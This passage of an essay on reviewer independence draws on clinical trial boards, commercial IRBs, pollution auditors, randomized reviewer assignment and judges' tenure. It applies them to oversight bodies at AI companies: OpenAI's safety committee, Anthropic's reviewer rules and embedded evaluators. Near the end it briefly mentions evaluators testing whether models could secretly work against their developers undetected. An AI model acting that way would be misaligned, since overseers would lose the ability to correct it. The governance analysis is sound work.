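Outside members should have less to fear from the executives whose projects they review, because they don't answer to them. Many large clinical trials have a committee made up entirely of outside members, known as a data monitoring committee or a data and safety monitoring board. It reviews the results while the trial is running and can recommend that the sponsor (the company or agency behind the trial) stop it because the treatment is doing harm, has already been shown to work, or has no realistic chance of working.

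The FDA's 2006 guidance on data monitoring committees for clinical trials recommends that members have no financial stake in the result and take no part in running the trial. It also warns against appointing people with strong prior views about the treatment. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, and it decides whether to follow their recommendation. But the committee reviews the results in a closed session, and only its members and the statisticians who prepare the figures should know which treatment is doing better, so that executives can't lobby for a favourable reading.

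The arrangement can stop very expensive projects. In December 2006, the board monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib recommended ending the trial after counting 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among those not taking it. Pfizer, which had spent roughly $800 million on development, ended the trial the same day.

The board for a large Merck trial of Vioxx had a harder time staying independent. In late 1999 it saw more deaths and heart problems in one group of patients than in the other, and let the trial continue. *What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz and colleagues, 2007) reports that the chair and his wife owned about $70,000 of Merck shares, and that Merck gave him a two-year consulting contract about two weeks before the trial ended. A chair who hopes for such a contract has something to lose, so he is under pressure even if nobody threatens him. This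 doesn't prove that the money influenced the board, because the painkiller taken by the other group might have been protecting their hearts, which would have made Vioxx look worse than it was.

Who appoints the board may matter as much as whether its members are outsiders. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. A US government institute had appointed the trial's monitoring board, so the members didn't need the company's goodwill to get their next appointment. The board told the company and the government in a letter that the figure was out of date and too flattering. The institute made the dispute public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon published a figure of 76%.

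An AI company would find it hard to copy the secrecy that protects these boards, because its own engineers run the tests and see the results first. By the time an outsider hears of a problem, the team may already have an explanation and a launch date it wants to keep. A trial board also has a narrower job, since it mostly compares outcomes in two groups of patients. An outsider judging Paul's containment plan has to learn about the company's systems from people like Paul.

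Outsiders who lack that knowledge may not say much. Lidz and colleagues (2012) recorded IRB meetings at leading US medical centres and found that community members participated less in the discussion than other members.

### Reviewers who live on fees

Commercial IRBs are companies that review research for a fee. Their members may never meet the investigators, which removes personal ties. But the company that wants its study approved usually chooses and pays the board, and can take its next study to another board.

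The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested this system in 2009 with a fictitious study. It invented a device company and an anti-scarring gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. The GAO gave the gel features that FDA guidance associates with significant risk, and submitted the study to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously without discovering that neither the company nor its researcher existed. Coast closed soon after the test became public.

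Two of the three boards turned the study down, so dependence on fees doesn't make a board approve everything. The test also can't show that commercial boards are worse than hospital ones, because GAO didn't send the study to any hospitals. It does show the danger of letting a company choose its board. If each board has a one-in-three chance of approving a terrible study, a company willing to try three boards has a 70% chance of approval. GAO reported in 2023 that independent IRBs, most of them commercial, reviewed 48% of research on new drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012.

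The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution inspections. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly changed the system for about half of 473 factories. Those factories got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

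The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI agent. Still, the auditors were outsiders before and after the reform, and most of their false readings disappeared once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. AI companies could pay into a common fund for evaluators, and a body outside their control could assign an evaluator to each company.

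### Choosing reviewers by lot

Random assignment can also make it harder to arrange favours in advance. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for conferences, designed partly as a defence against collusion rings. Conferences normally give each paper to the reviewers who match it best, so a reviewer who fakes a good match can get a friend's paper. The method's algorithm caps the probability that any given reviewer receives any given paper.

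It works in two steps. It first chooses a probability F for every pair of paper and reviewer so as to maximise the total expected match,

Σ (S × F), with 0 ≤ F ≤ q

Here S is the match between the paper and the reviewer's expertise, and q is the cap. Each paper's probabilities must add up to the number of reviews it needs, and each reviewer's can't add up to more than the number of papers she can handle. The algorithm then draws an assignment at random, respecting all these probabilities and limits.

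Using data from past conferences, Jecmen and colleagues found that they could cap a reviewer's chance of being assigned any given paper at 50% and still keep more than 90% of the best possible total match score. A reviewer colluding with a friend would then not be assigned the friend's paper at least half the time. Match scores only estimate expertise, so review quality could fall by more or less than 10%.

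A seven-member committee would probably lose more, because it has fewer good substitutes. Suppose two members read each plan closely, and for Paul's plan Ruth has a match of 0.9, Omar 0.8, two others 0.4 each, and the rest too little to be useful. The best pair, Ruth and Omar, totals 1.7. With a cap of 50%, each of the four has an even chance of being a reader, and the expected total is 1.25, or 74% of the best. The committee could avoid the weakest pair by using a further refinement by Jecmen and colleagues, which keeps close associates off the same paper. If Ruth and Omar never read the plan together, then at these probabilities exactly one of them always does.

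The lottery gives Paul less reason to cultivate a particular reviewer. But it doesn't stop a friend who happens to be picked from favoring him, as the Spanish promotion exams showed, and on a small committee all the members will eventually vote anyway.

### Who appoints members, and for how long

Members of OpenAI's SAG depend for reappointment on the people they review, and research on US state judges offers some evidence of how such dependence affects decisions. In *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, Shepherd (2009) examined state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998 and found that judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them were more likely to vote for that branch of government when it was a party to the case. Judges with permanent tenure, or in their last term before mandatory retirement, were not. States differ in other ways, but it is hard to explain the contrast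 with judges near retirement except by the wish to keep the job.

A short term is less of a problem if someone other than the chief executive decides whether to renew it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also serve one-year terms, but they choose their own successors, so the chief executive can't drop a trustee he finds difficult. The risk is that the trustees keep choosing their friends.

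Long, staggered, non-renewable terms protect members better. If a committee has seven members on one-year terms, an executive can replace them all in a year. If they serve seven-year terms and one term ends each year, the executive needs four years to appoint a majority. But long terms also protect lazy or mistaken members, and seven years is a very long time in AI. A three-year term might be a reasonable compromise. A member nearing the end of her term also starts to think about her next job, which may be with the company she is reviewing. A waiting period before she can join that company would help, though it might deter the specialists the committee most needs.

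A fixed term does not protect committee members if the company can dismiss them early. The charter of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post, lets the board's trustees remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how she decided a case. A safety committee could adopt the same rule, ideally with someone outside management judging whether the member broke the code.

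*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sets out five choices for an AI company: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. The paper offers options rather than recommending one design. The choices depend on each other; for example, independent members are of little use on a board that the company can ignore or abolish. Google dissolved an outside AI ethics council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, when employees protested against one of the members.

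Outsiders whose advice isn't binding can still resign in public. In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser weapons, voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. When Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway, nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The members could resign because their livelihoods didn't depend on Axon, whereas an employee would lose her salary and possibly her shares. But a group can resign only once, and doing so removes the company's critics from the board.

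### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Altman is the only director of the OpenAI Foundation who works in management, so the directors who make up the SSC have no boss there to fear. But they have other reasons to care how OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain reviewed the Foundation's ten directors in September 2026 and found that nine also sat on the company's board and six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Adam D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer.

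OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. That is a good rule, but nobody can check what a director considers. The agreements' limits on the SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, are easier to check, since he may sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. In 2024 OpenAI named D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the committee's other members. If all three still serve on it, three of the five current members also sit on the company's board.

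In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that the company had never pushed back. This is the clearest evidence so far that a safety body at an AI company can slow a launch, though it would be stronger if OpenAI had disclosed which models were involved. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they didn't much mind.

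The fifth member is Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board and to the SSC in September 2026. He can observe meetings of the company's board but not vote there. OpenAI had promised to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard of the company's first year under the agreements, notes that Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

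Few people are better qualified than Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and tested advanced models for the US government. The field is so small that he was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He may be judging the work of former OpenAI colleagues, a tie that neither university's list would include. But he has a career outside the company and a reputation for warning about the dangers of AI, so approving something reckless could hurt him more than opposing it.

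Recusal can also deprive an outside member's other employer of expertise. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but in that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. His appointment to OpenAI's committee therefore leaves the government without one of its specialists for testing any company's models.

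### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has some of the most detailed independence rules of any AI company. Since February the company has published regular reports on the risks of its models, and the July 2026 version of the policy describes how outsiders should review them. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company.

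The policy counts only family, romance and a shared home as close personal relationships. Ruth and Paul would pass, and so would former colleagues and people hoping for a job. But Anthropic also says it will choose reviewers whose incentives make them likely to be candid, for example by avoiding teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue, reputation and success. That addresses the commercial IRBs' problem directly, but it could be hard to apply, since most organisations that know how to test advanced models need access from a handful of developers.

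The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer, so Anthropic's executives can't pick a friendly one on their own. Reviewers may also publish criticism of the company's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information.

Outside reviewers have less influence on decisions. Anthropic requires an outside review only if the trustees ask for one, or if a report covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually approve the report first. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trustees and have 30 days to comment, so the company may already have acted by the time they do. Anthropic says it hopes to complete reviews earlier in future. The trustees have gained a more direct say, because they and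 the board must both approve the report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff would work inside the company as *embedded evaluators*, who see more than ordinary outside testers but are not employed by OpenAI.

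Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Transluce takes no payment but OpenAI supplies the computing power and desks. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce may report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets the full findings, including anything withheld from the public.

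Refusing payment frees Transluce from the pressure that commercial IRBs face, but it still needs OpenAI's goodwill. The pilot lasts six weeks, and the two organizations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled its terms. A harsh report in January might make it harder for Transluce to negotiate deeper access in February. Nothing suggests that Transluce would soften its findings for this reason, and its right to publish refusals gives OpenAI a reason not to retaliate. But its staff are in much the same position as Ruth when she needs Paul's computers next quarter.

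Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is in a more awkward position. Its main audience in this project is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that its client might buy has more at stake than a fee, and the rules for IRB members don't seem designed for that situation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

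Outside evaluators now have a stronger right to publish. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could release it. Under the new terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo can explain the limits of its work in public.

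Critics mostly object that the evaluators can't see enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak, one of the three researchers dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

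By early December Apollo was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes its head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. If it sees only part of one model's training, it may honestly report finding no problem there even if problems exist elsewhere. Apollo complained publicly while the pilot was still running, which is some evidence that it isn't staying silent in exchange for access.

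None of the evaluators has a halt vote. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot, warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. At OpenAI, the findings are most likely to influence decisions through the SSC, which receives them unedited from Transluce and can hear its complaints about access directly. That could make the committee less dependent on what executives choose to tell it. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own to follow up a technical report.

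Embedded evaluators could also give worried employees someone to talk to who has no power over their careers, but the rules make that difficult. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee would therefore have to let the company know she wanted to speak to an outsider, only weeks after the dispute over Korbak's contacts with METR.
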